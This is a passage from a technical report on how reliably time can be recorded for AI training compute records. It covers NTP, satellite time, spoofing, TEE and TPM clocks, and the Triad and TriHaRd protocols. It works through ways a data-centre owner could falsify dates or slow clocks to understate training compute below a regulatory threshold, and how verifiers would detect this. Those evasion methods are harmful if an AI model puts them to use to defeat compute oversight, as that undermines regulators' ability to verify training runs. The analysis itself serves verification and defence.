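The Network Time Protocol (NTP) arranges time servers in levels. Servers at the top take their time from a reference such as a satellite receiver, and each lower level synchronises to the one above. Mills and colleagues calculate a client's maximum error as half the total round-trip delay to the reference plus the dispersion, which covers measurement error and grows by 15 microseconds per second (15 ppm) between corrections. With a total delay of 40 milliseconds and a dispersion of 10 milliseconds, the maximum error is 30 milliseconds, rising to 84 milliseconds after an hour without a correction.

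The IETF's *Network Time Protocol Version 5* (2024), a draft from the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, keeps this sum but allows other models of drift in place of the constant 15 ppm.

NTP authentication is optional, so a client that doesn't use it may accept a forged reply from somebody on the network path. A client can ask several servers and discard those whose time disagrees with the rest, which works as long as most of the servers are honest and the messages travel normally. Nasrullah and Anwar cite research that found a few malicious servers in the public pool could disrupt NTP across a continent.

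Network Time Security (NTS) adds authentication to NTP. The client and server first agree on secret keys over an encrypted connection. The server then attaches to each reply a code that nobody without the keys can produce, so an attacker on the network can't alter or forge a reply without being detected. NTS doesn't change how the offset is calculated, so it is about as accurate as NTP. It also can't correct the error when an authentic server's clock is wrong.

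The Precision Time Protocol (PTP) is designed for higher accuracy within a local network. It too estimates delay from messages in both directions, but the network hardware records when each message passes, so delays in the operating system don't affect the estimate. Switches that support PTP also measure how long they hold each message. Ordinary internet routers don't, so PTP can't achieve the same accuracy with a distant server. Nasrullah and Anwar note that a compromised device on the network can alter the rate of other clocks even when the messages carry two layers of authentication.

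| Protocol | Typical accuracy | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| NTP | Hundreds of microseconds on a fast local network; tens of milliseconds with rare corrections | Authentication optional; comparison of several servers |
| NTS | About the same as NTP | Detects forged and altered messages; doesn't prevent delay |
| PTP | Below a microsecond on a local network with suitable hardware | Depends on the installation; vulnerable to compromised devices and to delay |

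Authentication doesn't prevent delay because the code verifies a message's contents and origin, not how long it took to arrive. An attacker who can't read or change a reply can still hold it for 100 milliseconds before passing it on. The code is still valid when the reply arrives, but the time in it was correct only when the server sent it. Nasrullah and Anwar say that every method of transferring time is sensitive to delay in this way. The whole added delay becomes an error in a one-way broadcast, but only half of it does in a two-way exchange where just one message is delayed.

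If the client rejects round trips of 0.2 seconds or longer, delay can shift its clock by no more than 0.1 seconds. An attacker who delays every message beyond that limit can still stop the client from synchronising, but the client then detects that it is in holdover and can calculate its growing error from E(t).

NTS with such a limit is more than enough for notification dates and chip-hour totals, while PTP is useful mainly for matching very frequent messages in different devices' logs.

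### Timestamps given as intervals

A log entry that reads 12:00:00.000 looks equally exact whether the device last synchronised a minute or a year ago. Google's clock service TrueTime shows the uncertainty by returning the earliest and latest that the true time could be. If a clock reads R, the true time lies between R − E(t) and R + E(t), where E(t) is the error bound from above.

Event A certainly came before event B if the latest possible time of A is earlier than the earliest possible time of B. If both clocks have the same maximum error E, their readings must be more than 2E apart to establish the order.

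Suppose a server saves a finished model and records the time as 12:00:00. It last synchronised ten days earlier, to within 0.05 seconds, and drifts by at most 15 ppm, so E is about 13 seconds and the true time lies between 11:59:47 and 12:00:13. A second server, accurate to 0.05 seconds, records the start of a safety test at 12:00:30. The intervals don't overlap, so the first server saved the model before the test started. If the second server had recorded 12:00:10, the intervals would overlap and the order would be unknown, even though its reading is ten seconds later.

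Google's Spanner database uses these intervals to keep its transactions in order. It gives each transaction a timestamp no earlier than the latest possible current time, then waits until that time has certainly passed before making the change visible. Any transaction that starts afterwards gets a later timestamp. The wait grows with the clock's uncertainty, and Nasrullah and Anwar point out that an attacker could slow such a database down by increasing that uncertainty. A training log doesn't have to wait, because it can store both ends of each interval for an auditor to use when comparing records later.

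If a run's start and end times are uncertain, so is its duration. The shortest possible duration is from the latest possible start to the earliest possible end, and the longest is from the earliest possible start to the latest possible end. If the start of a 30-day run is known to within 1 second and the end to within 40 seconds, the duration is 30 days plus or minus 41 seconds, an uncertainty of 0.0016%. A cautious regulator could use the longest possible duration to calculate an upper limit on the compute.

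### Leap seconds

UTC follows atomic clocks, but timekeepers have occasionally added an extra second, called a leap second, to keep it close to the Earth's slightly irregular rotation. According to International Business Times' *World's Timekeepers Vote to Scrap Leap Seconds*, they have added 27 since 1972, the last on 31 December 2016. Some companies spread the extra second over a day, which makes their clocks run about 12 ppm slow that day. Mediasat's *Leap seconds will be scrapped in 2027* (2026) reports that large providers handle leap seconds differently, so two otherwise accurate logs could disagree by up to a second around the time one is added.

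No training record made since the start of 2017 contains a leap second, and future records are very unlikely to contain one. On 15 October 2026 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the international body responsible for units of measurement, voted to end leap seconds from 20 May 2027. Slovenske novice's *Prestopna sekunda se poslavlja* reports that the decision also rules out any adjustment before that date. UTC may then differ from the Earth's rotation by up to an hour, a gap that will probably take more than a thousand years to build up.

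GPS time omits the leap seconds already added to UTC, so it is now 18 seconds ahead. Software that reads GPS time without correcting for this gives every record a timestamp 18 seconds too late.

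## Can satellite time be relied on?

An honest operator can rely on satellite time for a compute record. It is normally accurate to well under a microsecond, and an ordinary server clock drifts by at most about nine seconds in a week without it. The known faults in satellite time have been either far too small to affect a training total or so large that the logged date would be in the wrong decade. Satellite time is much less useful to a verifier who doubts the operator, because the operator controls the antenna that receives the signal.

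### How a receiver finds the time

Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) include the American GPS and the European Galileo. Each satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts its position and the time it sent the signal. The receiver uses its own cheap clock to record when the signal arrives, then converts the travel time into a distance. Any error in that clock affects all the distances equally. If the clock is a millisecond fast, every satellite seems 300 km too far away.

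For satellite i, the measured distance is

ρᵢ = dᵢ + c × b

where dᵢ is the true distance, c the speed of light and b the amount by which the receiver's clock is ahead. The true distance depends on the receiver's three coordinates, so there are four unknowns, and the receiver needs four satellites to solve for them. It therefore finds its position and its clock error together. An antenna bolted to a roof has a known position, and then a single satellite is enough to find b. Hubert, in *The July Galileo Outage*, equates a clock error of 3 nanoseconds with about one metre of distance.

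Solving for b gives the time in the satellite system's own scale. To convert it to a UTC date, a receiver also uses the week number, the number of seconds since the week began, and the UTC correction, all of which GPS broadcasts. Each of these can be wrong independently. A bad correction has set clocks wrong by microseconds, while a misread week number makes the date wrong by almost twenty years.

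Under the US government's published standard, the correction that GPS receivers apply to produce UTC must be accurate to within 40 nanoseconds 95% of the time. *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly* (Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues) reports that a receiver applying the correction can produce UTC to within a few nanoseconds. The European GNSS Agency's *European GNSS (Galileo) Initial Services Open Service Quarterly Performance Report* (2019) gives a similar figure for Galileo, 14.4 nanoseconds or better for 95% of days.

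A data centre typically connects a rooftop antenna to a time server, which passes the time to the other machines by NTP or PTP. This gives sites on different continents the same time without a dedicated link between them. *A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (Baweja, 2026) lists data centres among the users of satellite time, along with power grids, mobile networks and financial exchanges. NTP adds hundreds of microseconds of error over the last few metres between the time server and the other machines, so where it is used, the satellites contribute almost none of the error in a server's log.

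### Jamming and spoofing

Satellite signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can jam them. A jammed receiver loses its lock on the satellites and reports the loss, so the time server can widen the error interval on its timestamps while it is in holdover, running on the site's own clock. The attacker can't choose the error, which depends only on how far that clock drifts before the signal returns.

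Spoofing is harder to notice. Suppose a false signal delays all the satellites by the same time s. Every measured distance grows by c × s, and the receiver's equation becomes

ρᵢ + c × s = dᵢ + c × (b + s)

If an attacker delays all the satellite signals equally, the receiver's calculated position doesn't change, the four equations it solves for position and time still agree, and the whole delay becomes an error in the receiver's clock. Nasrullah and Anwar describe a version of this attack that takes only one antenna, in which the attacker records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them late.

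Baweja measured how far a false satellite signal can shift a receiver's time, using recordings from JammerTest 2024, which exposed commercial receivers to controlled interference in Norway. One receiver's time shifted by about 1.01 milliseconds while it reported an accuracy of 51 nanoseconds or better, so the true error was about 20,000 times the reported one. However, this receiver was a positioning model, and the timing-grade version has an additional check on its clock. The receiver also didn't log its clock error, so Baweja reconstructed it from the recorded distances to the satellites.

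Many time servers steer an oscillator by the satellite signal and raise an alarm if the two disagree. Baweja argues that a slow enough attack avoids the alarm, because the steering keeps up with the false signal and the disagreement stays small. The error can then grow without limit as long as the attack continues.

For a compute record, the speed of the shift matters more than its eventual size. If someone compares the satellite time with an independent clock that drifts by at most 15 ppm, a false signal can go unnoticed only if it shifts time at about that rate or slower, which adds up to at most about 39 seconds over a 30-day run. That is far less than the 5.7 days the prover in the earlier example had to hide to stay below the European threshold. A false signal could also carry the wrong date, but any second source of time would expose it.

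Comparing the satellites with each other can also reveal the attack. The clock errors that Baweja calculated from the individual satellites normally agreed to about 22 nanoseconds. They agreed less closely under the false signal, and the disagreement passed an alarm level of 110 nanoseconds about 17 minutes into the recording, some four minutes before the full shift. A more careful spoofer might keep the satellites in better agreement. Once alerted, a receiver can ignore the satellites and keep time with its own oscillator. Baweja estimates that this would add less than half a microsecond of error in the first minute, but has not checked the estimate against an independent measurement.

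Interference also occurs outside tests. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection* refers to "frequent spoofing events" in recent years and says that standards for civil aviation receivers now include Galileo's authentication. Confirmed effects on timing users in 2025 and 2026 are much harder to find than reports of disturbed navigation, so the Norwegian test gives a better idea of the possible error than any incident from those years.

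### When the system itself is wrong

A fault in the satellite system can send the wrong time to users everywhere, even without an attack. On 25 January 2016, GPS satellites began broadcasting a bad UTC correction. Fifteen satellites, half of those available, sent it at some point over the next 13.7 hours. The US Air Force, quoted by the timing company Chronos Technology (2016), said that a fault in the ground software appeared when operators removed the oldest satellite from service.

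Kovach and colleagues found that the correction made UTC wrong by 13.0 microseconds, or 13.7 in receivers that ignored one of its terms. Positioning and GPS time itself were unaffected. The reference date in the bad data was almost two years old, although such data is normally valid for only six days, so a receiver that followed the specification would have rejected it. Every user also had at least one satellite with correct data in view. Many receivers rejected the bad data, but *The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks* (Yao, Lombardi and colleagues, 2017) reports that many thousands of clocks were wrong. If the fault had begun partway through a 30-day training run, it would have changed the recorded duration by only about five parts in a trillion.

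The week number can cause a far larger error. The main civil GPS signal transmits it in ten bits, so the count runs from 0 to 1,023 and then restarts at zero. This happened in August 1999 and again on 6 April 2019, 18 seconds before midnight UTC. A receiver that didn't allow for the reset would have mistaken 7 April 2019 for 22 August 1999.

The US government's page *GPS Week Number Rollover* says that many devices had problems that day, and that others failed months earlier or later. It also warns of a bug in older versions of GPSD, a program that passes GPS time to computers. On 24 October 2021, the bug could set the system date back 1,024 weeks to March 2002, the same jump as before, although this time GPS was working correctly. Newer GPS signals use 13 bits for the week number, which is enough to count 157 years before it rolls over.

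New York City's wireless network for public services failed in the 2019 reset. According to Gartner's *NYCWiN Incident Assessment* (2019), its radio sites lost contact with the satellites, ran for some hours on stored time and then dropped out of the network one by one. Full service returned on 17 April. An update to the receivers' outdated firmware would have prevented the failure and was already on sale, but technicians would have had to visit every site to install it.

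If a training cluster's date jumped back by 1,024 weeks during a run, the log would show the run ending almost twenty years before it started. The error would be obvious, and an inspector could correct it by adding the 1,024 weeks back. A short job that started and finished after the jump would be more misleading, because its duration would look normal even though its date was wrong.

Galileo had the longest outage of the three. The European GNSS Agency declared the signals unusable from 12 July 2019 and announced their return on the evening of 17 July, with full service from 22 July. The fault was in the ground control centres, which could no longer calculate fresh orbit and clock data for the satellites to broadcast. Hubert attributes the length of the outage partly to a backup system being unavailable while staff installed new equipment. By the time staff understood the problem, the last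 good data was too old, and they had to determine all the orbits and clocks from scratch.

The satellites kept transmitting throughout the outage. Dovis, Minetto and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the Signal Outage*, found that the signals were still marked "healthy" on 15 July, although the data in them was old. Their research receiver, which did not apply the four-hour limit on the age of the data, gave positions that were wrong by about 500 metres or more. A signal travels 500 metres in about 1.7 microseconds, so a clock using the same data would probably have been wrong by microseconds too. A commercial receiver that they set to use only Galileo gave no position, which is safer.

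| Event | Error in the time | Size of the effect on a compute record |
|---|---|---|
| GPS correction fault, January 2016 | 13.0 or 13.7 microseconds | Microseconds |
| GPS week-number reset, April 2019 | 1,024 weeks in receivers that misread the date | Years |
| Galileo outage, July 2019 | No usable time for almost six days | None with another source of time; up to 7.5 seconds for a Galileo-only site with a 15 ppm clock |
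| Spoofing test in Norway, 2024 | 1.01 milliseconds | Milliseconds |
| Interference, 2025 and 2026 | No well-documented figure for a data centre | Seconds if it only blocks the signal for a few days; potentially more if it goes on falsifying the time |

### A week without satellites

Suppose a data centre's clocks are correct when it loses all satellite signals for a week (604,800 seconds), and it has no other source of time. The greatest possible error is the drift bound given earlier for each type of oscillator, multiplied by the length of the outage.

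| Clock | Drift bound | Greatest error after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quartz, never calibrated | 100 ppm | 60 seconds |
| Computer clock that had been synchronised | 15 ppm | 9.1 seconds |
| TCXO | 5 ppm | 3.0 seconds |
| OCXO | 0.05 ppm | 30 milliseconds |
| Rubidium | 0.0005 ppm | 0.3 milliseconds |

Ageing adds little in a week. An ordinary crystal that ages by 5 ppm a year would gain or lose another 0.03 seconds.

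If the outage fell in the last week of a 30-day run, the computer clock's 9.1-second error would change the recorded duration by 0.00035%. On the example cluster of 10,000 chips, 9.1 seconds of computing amounts to 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, compared with a European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The outage would have to last 46 days before the same clock could be off by a minute.

Matching logs from different machines is more demanding. If the servers lose their common time source and drift separately, two of them can disagree by up to 18 seconds after a week. If the time server keeps running and the others continue to follow it, they drift together and agree closely with one another. Their shared time may be nine seconds from UTC, but an inspector can still establish the order of events within the site. An OCXO in the time server would also keep the site within 30 milliseconds of UTC, for a few hundred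 dollars.

Problems can also occur when the signal returns. If the clock gained nine seconds during the outage and software sets it back in one step, the log will contain the same nine seconds twice. Slowing the clock by 500 ppm instead removes the error in five hours without repeating any times. Either way, the log should record the size of the correction so that an auditor can estimate the error in earlier timestamps.

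### When the prover controls the antenna

Like the clock defences described earlier, most protections for satellite time depend on the site owner wanting the right time. A prover who wants a false date can choose where to put the antenna and ignore any alarm.

Nasrullah and Anwar note that somebody with physical access to a receiver can feed it a false signal directly, with the same results as an attack over the air. A genuine satellite receiver on the roof is therefore not evidence that the data centre's logs carry genuine satellite time, even if nobody has tampered with the servers' clocks.

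Road transport has a similar problem, since a haulage company may not want an accurate record of its drivers' hours. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph with authenticated Galileo data since December 2025. Tachographs also have seals, approved workshops inspect them, and the police can stop a truck and compare the record with its actual location. To rely on satellite time from an unwilling data centre, a regulator would need similar access to the receiver, the antenna cable and the connection to the logging device.

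### Signed satellite data

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) lets a receiver check that the data in a signal came from Galileo. It has been operational since 24 July 2025, and some timing receivers include it. The European GNSS Service Centre states that OSNMA helps receivers identify data that isn't authentic, but "does not prevent spoofing" or protect against jamming.

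*Improving Galileo OSNMA Time To First Authenticated Fix* (Galan, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues, 2024) explains how OSNMA, Galileo's system for authenticating its navigation data, works. A satellite broadcasts its data, followed by a short code calculated from the data with a secret key. It then broadcasts the key in the next 30-second block. The receiver verifies the key, recalculates the code and checks that it matches the one the satellite sent. Only Galileo can produce a correct code until it releases the key, but anyone can after that, so the receiver must confirm that it had the data and the code before the release.

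To be certain, the receiver needs its own clock, accurate to within 30 seconds. For some codes Galileo releases the key five minutes later, so 330 seconds is enough. The receiver can get this approximate time from an external clock or a secure network connection. A clock that drifts by at most 15 ppm would stay within 30 seconds for 23 days after its last correction and within 330 seconds for about 250 days.

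OSNMA is of limited use for compute records because a receiver's clock must already be correct to within half a minute before the receiver can safely authenticate anything. That accuracy is already enough for notification dates and for the length of a long run. OSNMA is more useful to power grids and mobile networks, which need time accurate to microseconds.

OSNMA also can't rule out delay. If an attacker records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it ten seconds later, the data and codes are still authentic, just as a delayed NTS reply still passes its check. Baweja cites a proof by Narula and Humphreys that no one-way transfer of time is secure against an attacker who can replay messages. A receiver with an independent clock can reject signals that arrive more than 30 seconds late, which limits the error to about 30 seconds. But if the receiver keeps correcting that clock from the delayed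 signal, the attacker can gradually increase the delay and the limit no longer holds.

The next step is to authenticate the signal itself, whose arrival time the receiver measures, as well as the data it carries. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) describes a service that encrypts one of Galileo's signals and later gives users the means to check it. Internal testing began in December 2025, and the plan was to encrypt the signal on all but three satellites during 2026. In July 2026 the Centre still described the service as a future addition. The service should make false signals much harder to generate, but a replayed recording of the genuine encrypted signal would still carry the right code, although it would arrive late.

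### Independent sources of time

Using several satellite systems protects mainly against a fault in one of them. When Galileo broadcast old data in July 2019, a receiver could fall back on GPS if it rejected that data. Dovis and colleagues' research receiver didn't reject it, and its combined GPS and Galileo positions were also wrong by hundreds of metres. Using two systems helps less against jamming, because one transmitter can jam both, and they share the same antenna and cable.

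A good clock on site can detect an attack as well as bridge an outage. *GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks* (2026) describes a security design for mobile networks that includes a second oscillator, which the satellite signal doesn't steer. If the two clocks move apart while the receiver still has its lock, the system attributes the difference to the satellite signal. If the receiver has lost its lock, the system treats this as an ordinary outage and goes into holdover. The more stable the second oscillator, the more slowly an attacker must shift the time to avoid detection. Over 30 days, a false signal could shift the time undetected by about 0.13 seconds if the second oscillator is an OCXO that drifts by up to 0.05 ppm, and by about 1.3 milliseconds if it is a rubidium clock.

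Optical fibre can carry time from a national laboratory without using radio, and because messages can travel both ways, the two ends can measure the delay between them. Another alternative is eLoran, a system of powerful low-frequency radio transmitters on the ground. Chronos Technology's slides show that the 2016 GPS fault had no effect on it, but each region needs its own transmitters. Satellites in low orbit can reach the whole world with a stronger signal than GPS. At 800 km they are about 25 times closer than GPS satellites, so with the same transmitter and antenna the signal would be roughly 640 times as strong. It would be harder to jam, but could still be jammed from nearby.

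An outside laboratory can also measure a site's clock directly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this by having the customer's equipment and its own observe the same satellites at the same time. Each measures the difference between its own clock and the satellite's. Subtracting one result from the other removes the satellite's clock error and leaves the difference between the two clocks on the ground. NIST uses this method to steer a clock in Hawaii from Colorado, 5,324 km away, and usually keeps it within 10 nanoseconds of NIST's time.

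Such a service would be useful for AI governance because someone other than the prover would hold a continuous record of the site's clock error. The regulator would still have to make sure that the measuring equipment at the site receives genuine satellite signals, and that the clock it measures is the one used to timestamp the training logs.

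## Can the owner of the chips misreport the time?

Yes, whoever administers an ordinary server can set its clock to any date or change its speed. Trusted execution environments and security chips restrict this, but they mostly protect a count of elapsed time. The date still has to come from outside, over a network that the owner controls. But a clock slow enough to hide a large training run is easy to detect if somebody else compares it with UTC once a day.

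### Who sets a server's clock

Software has to be able to change a computer's clock to correct drift. Time programs such as NTP do this with an operating system command that anyone with administrator rights, including the owner, can also use.

The hardware counter beneath the clock is better protected. Nasrullah and Anwar note that modern processors don't let the operating system overwrite it. However, a server often runs several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, under a program called a hypervisor. The hypervisor can offset or scale the counter value that each virtual machine reads. These functions help virtual machines share a processor, but they also let whoever runs the hypervisor give a virtual machine the wrong time.

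When an AI developer rents its machines, the cloud company runs the hypervisor, but a developer that owns its data centre controls the hypervisor, the operating system, the local time server and the satellite antenna.

### What changes inside a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can stop the owner from editing a record or extracting the key that signs it, but it doesn't necessarily protect the clock. Intel's SGX, for example, protects part of a program in an area called an enclave, while the operating system remains outside and under the owner's control.

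In the first version of SGX, an enclave could read the processor's counter only through the operating system, which could return a false value. In newer versions, the enclave reads the counter directly, and nobody can change the value while the enclave runs uninterrupted. But the operating system still decides when the enclave runs. If an enclave reads 12:00 and the operating system then pauses it for an hour, the enclave may write 12:00 on a record at 13:00. The AEX-Notify feature notifies the enclave of an interruption but does not report how long it lasted.

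Intel withdrew SGX's trusted-time function from Linux in 2020. According to Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces*, a support page last reviewed in 2021, an enclave on a Linux server cannot get trusted time from SGX itself. Intel explains elsewhere that server hardware lacks the Platform Services Enclave, the component that supplied the time. Even where the function worked, a compromised operating system could delay its response.

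The support page suggests getting the time from a remote source or a separate security chip, through the part of the program that runs outside the enclave. The owner controls that part too, and can delay even a signed answer.

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Bettinger and colleagues summarise how each handles time. TDX gives the virtual machine a protected version of the counter that software inside can't write to. If the hypervisor shifts the counter during a pause, the processor reports an error when the virtual machine tries to resume. AMD's SecureTSC feature isolates the counters instead, so a change made by the hypervisor or by one virtual machine doesn't affect the others. However, a whole operating system is much harder to audit than a small enclave, and researchers are still looking for weaknesses in both systems.

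These products mainly protect a customer from a dishonest cloud company, but a regulator has to consider that the customer may want a false date. A developer that chooses the operating system inside the virtual machine can set that system's calendar clock wrongly, even if the counter underneath is sound. The verifier therefore needs an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware, that the virtual machine runs software the verifier has approved. That software must also get the date from an authenticated outside source, because the counter measures only elapsed time.

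*On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes a system for small devices whose "trusted global timestamp" is the number of ticks since the last restart. Firmware at the highest privilege level can set the register that holds this number, so the timestamp is only as trustworthy as that firmware.

### The Trusted Platform Module

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip, separate from the main processor, that stores keys and signs statements about the computer. It has its own clock. The manual page tpm2-tools' *tpm2_gettime(1)* lists what the chip returns when software requests the time:

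- the milliseconds since the TPM last started
- a longer-running clock, also in milliseconds, that counts the time the TPM has had power
- the number of resets and restarts
- a "safe" flag, which confirms that the TPM has never reported a higher clock value than the present one

None of these is a calendar date. A verifier can attach a date by noting when a signed reading arrived, then use the clock to calculate later times. But the owner can interfere with that calculation. tpm2-tools' *tpm2_clockrateadjust(1)* describes a command that speeds up or slows down the clock to match real time better. Another command sets the clock forward. It can't turn the clock back, because the code in the *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2014), the specification from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, rejects any value lower than the current one.

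| Technology | Source of time | Who can alter it | What reveals a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Processor counter; outside source for the date | The operating system or hypervisor, while the enclave is paused | AEX-Notify reveals the pause, but not its length |
| Intel TDX | Protected counter for the virtual machine; outside source for the date | The hypervisor can attempt a shift | An error when the virtual machine tries to resume |
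| AMD SEV-SNP with SecureTSC | Separate counter for each virtual machine; outside source for the date | The hypervisor or another virtual machine can change its own view, but not this counter | The design relies on isolation, not on an alarm |
| TPM | Its own clock, without a date | The owner can change the rate or set the clock forward | Comparison with outside time; reset and restart counts reveal power interruptions |

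### A clock that runs a third slow

Bettinger and colleagues report that an owner can make a TPM's clock run up to 32.5% faster or slower than real time. That is more than 3,000 times the worst drift of an ordinary quartz crystal.

In 30 days, the earlier example cluster of 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation performs 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold. If the record takes its times from a TPM that runs 32.5% slow, the run appears to last

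30 × (1 − 0.325) = 20.25 days

and the calculated total falls to about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the threshold.

But after 24 hours, the same clock is 0.325 × 24 = 7.8 hours behind. One outside time check a day would reveal this, even if the check was accurate only to within a few minutes. It would also reveal the much smaller slowdown needed to bring this run just below 10^25 FLOP, which is about 2.5%, or 36 minutes a day. A quartz clock that hasn't been tampered with would be off by at most nine seconds a day.

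The verifier sends the TPM a nonce, a fresh random number, and the TPM signs it together with its clock reading. If the reply arrives within ten seconds, the reading can't be more than ten seconds old. Two readings taken 24 hours apart on the slowed clock would differ by only 16.2 hours. The owner might say the machine was off for the other 7.8 hours, since the clock counts only time with power, but then the signed reset or restart count should also have gone up.

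A daily check leaves some uncertainty about the hours in between. Suppose the clock is right at every check and its rate stays within the 32.5% range. Because the owner can also set the clock forward, it could be up to 7.8 hours ahead when the run starts and 7.8 hours behind when the run ends. The log would then be at most 15.6 hours short, and the total would still be about 1.003 × 10^25 FLOP. That is barely over the threshold, so a verifier concerned with close cases would want more frequent checks. Hourly checks would limit the error at each end to about 20 minutes.

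The TPM also doesn't monitor the AI chips' activity. The verifier has to know that the logging software uses the TPM's clock, which again requires attestation of that software.

### Enclaves that compare their clocks

Reading a TPM takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, which is too slow for some programs. Triad, a protocol that Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer published in 2023, instead has a group of SGX enclaves keep time together. Each enclave monitors its processor's counter. After an interruption, it treats its time as unreliable and requests a timestamp from the other enclaves. If none of them can supply one, it contacts an outside time server.

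The original software was not public, so Bettinger and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. They ran three enclaves ("nodes") and a time server on one 32-core machine. Even without an attack, the nodes drifted by the roughly 110 to 210 ppm mentioned earlier, above NTP's bound of 15 ppm.

Triad's clock-speed error has been attributed to its short calibration. NTP measures a clock's speed over longer periods, from 16 seconds to 36 hours. An unnoticed delay of 0.1 milliseconds causes an error of 100 ppm in a one-second measurement, but only 1 ppm in a 100-second measurement. Even an error of 210 ppm adds up to only about nine minutes over 30 days.

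Triad's rule for combining clocks is a more serious problem. A node that receives a timestamp later than its own adopts the later time. This stops time from running backwards, but it also makes every node follow the fastest clock. In an eight-hour experiment with no attacker, nodes jumped forward by 50 to 70 milliseconds when they adopted a faster neighbour's time.

Bettinger and colleagues then gave one node a dishonest host that delayed some of its messages. When they made that node's clock run too fast, it gained 113 milliseconds every second, and the two honest nodes repeatedly jumped forward to its time. Those two nodes could then pass the error to other honest nodes.

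A developer that wanted to hide computation would need a slow clock. A clock deliberately made to run slow lost 91 milliseconds a second, and the error did not spread beyond the dishonest machine. At that rate, a 30-day run would appear to last 27.3 days, and the example cluster's total would fall to about 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The error lasted only while interruptions were rare. When they were frequent, the machine repeatedly returned to its neighbours' time and was never more than about 150 milliseconds behind.

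### How TriHaRd limits the error

*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents a replacement protocol. Each node sets its clock from an outside time server using a simplified form of NTP. It first measures the counter's speed over a long interval, such as 100 seconds, and then makes only small corrections. Nodes still compare their clocks but no longer copy each other's time, so a fast clock can't make the others jump ahead.

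A node may issue timestamps only after its clock agrees with the time server and enough of the other nodes. The agreement must be mutual, because a dishonest host could delay a reply so that a slow clock appears correct to its own node. In the experiments, each node also had to repeat the comparison after 1.5 seconds if no interruption had triggered one sooner. A host can therefore no longer protect a bad clock by leaving the node undisturbed. A separate check raises an alarm if the counter jumps by more than 100 microseconds during an interruption.

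| Test | Triad | TriHaRd |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, one machine | Drift of hundreds of microseconds a second or more | Within 50 microseconds of the reference; drift of at most about 0.3 ppm |
| No attack, several machines | Off by tens of milliseconds to seconds | Within 1 millisecond |
| One node with a slowed clock | That node loses 93 milliseconds a second | That node stays within 130 microseconds |

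The attacked TriHaRd node could issue timestamps only 60% of the time, compared with 99.98% for the honest nodes. When Bettinger and colleagues sped up a node's clock, the checks always stopped the node from issuing timestamps once its clock exceeded the permitted difference.

The attack tests used three nodes on a single machine. The multi-machine test, on rented servers in Microsoft's cloud, covered only normal operation. Those servers lacked full support for AEX-Notify, so the software had to imitate it. The results are good evidence that the new rules stop the known attacks on Triad, but weaker evidence of how the protocol would perform in a large data centre under attack.

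For AI governance, TriHaRd's assumption about who owns the machines matters more than the 130 microseconds. TriHaRd works if dishonest hosts are a minority, such as one of three or two of five. A developer that owns its data centre controls all the hosts there, so adding more of its own servers wouldn't help. The verifier would have to run some of the nodes itself or place them with independent operators. The longer distances between nodes would make the comparison less exact, but it would still be accurate enough for a compute record.

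TriHaRd's threat model also assumes an attacker who wants the time service to keep working. A developer could instead block the service, which would leave a gap in the record rather than a false time. The program that writes the record should also run and sign inside a TEE. Otherwise, the owner could change a correct timestamp as soon as it left the enclave.

### What AI chips have and what they would need

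SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP run on a server's main processor, while training computation happens mostly on separate AI chips (accelerators). Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, finds little public documentation of these chips' security features. He quotes Nvidia's H100 product brief, which lists secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation. Together these features restrict the chip to firmware signed by the manufacturer and prevent the owner from returning to an older, vulnerable version, but none of them supplies a trusted date.

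Nvidia also offers confidential computing, which extends protection from a TEE on the main processor to the accelerator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, April 2025) described it as an early version limited to a single server, with no claim to withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Software built on such a system can sign a record of the loaded code and data, which helps establish what ran but not when it ran.

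Petrie and Aarne propose adding flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) to AI chips. A small "guarantee processor" would monitor whether the accelerator's use complied with agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect both against physical tampering. Their design goals include "accurate timekeeping", and they want the guarantee processor to have a reliable real-time clock for any rule that depends on time. The device could also sign statements about its use, which would need correct dates.

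An earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), calls for a real-time clock that the tamper detection covers and that resists attacks on the clock itself. It also proposes power from batteries or another independent supply, so the security functions keep working when the owner unplugs the chip. A battery would also keep the clock running, which matters because a clock that stops during a power cut has no record of how long the cut lasted.

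The memo doesn't specify how accurate the clock must be. After a year without correction, a sealed clock would be wrong by about 53 minutes if it drifted at 100 ppm, and by less than three minutes at 5 ppm. Either clock would usually put a record on the right day, if somebody set it correctly to begin with.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in FlexHEG hardware would displace the others in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Adding a device to existing accelerators would be faster, but an attacker might find the device easier to separate from the chip.

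### Licences that count work instead of days

A regulator can limit a chip's use even if the chip has no calendar clock. In Petrie's offline licensing proposal, a chip works only if it has a signed licence from the regulator. The licence names the chip and permits a set number of clock cycles, which are the ticks that pace the chip's calculations. The chip subtracts the cycles it uses and stops when none are left.

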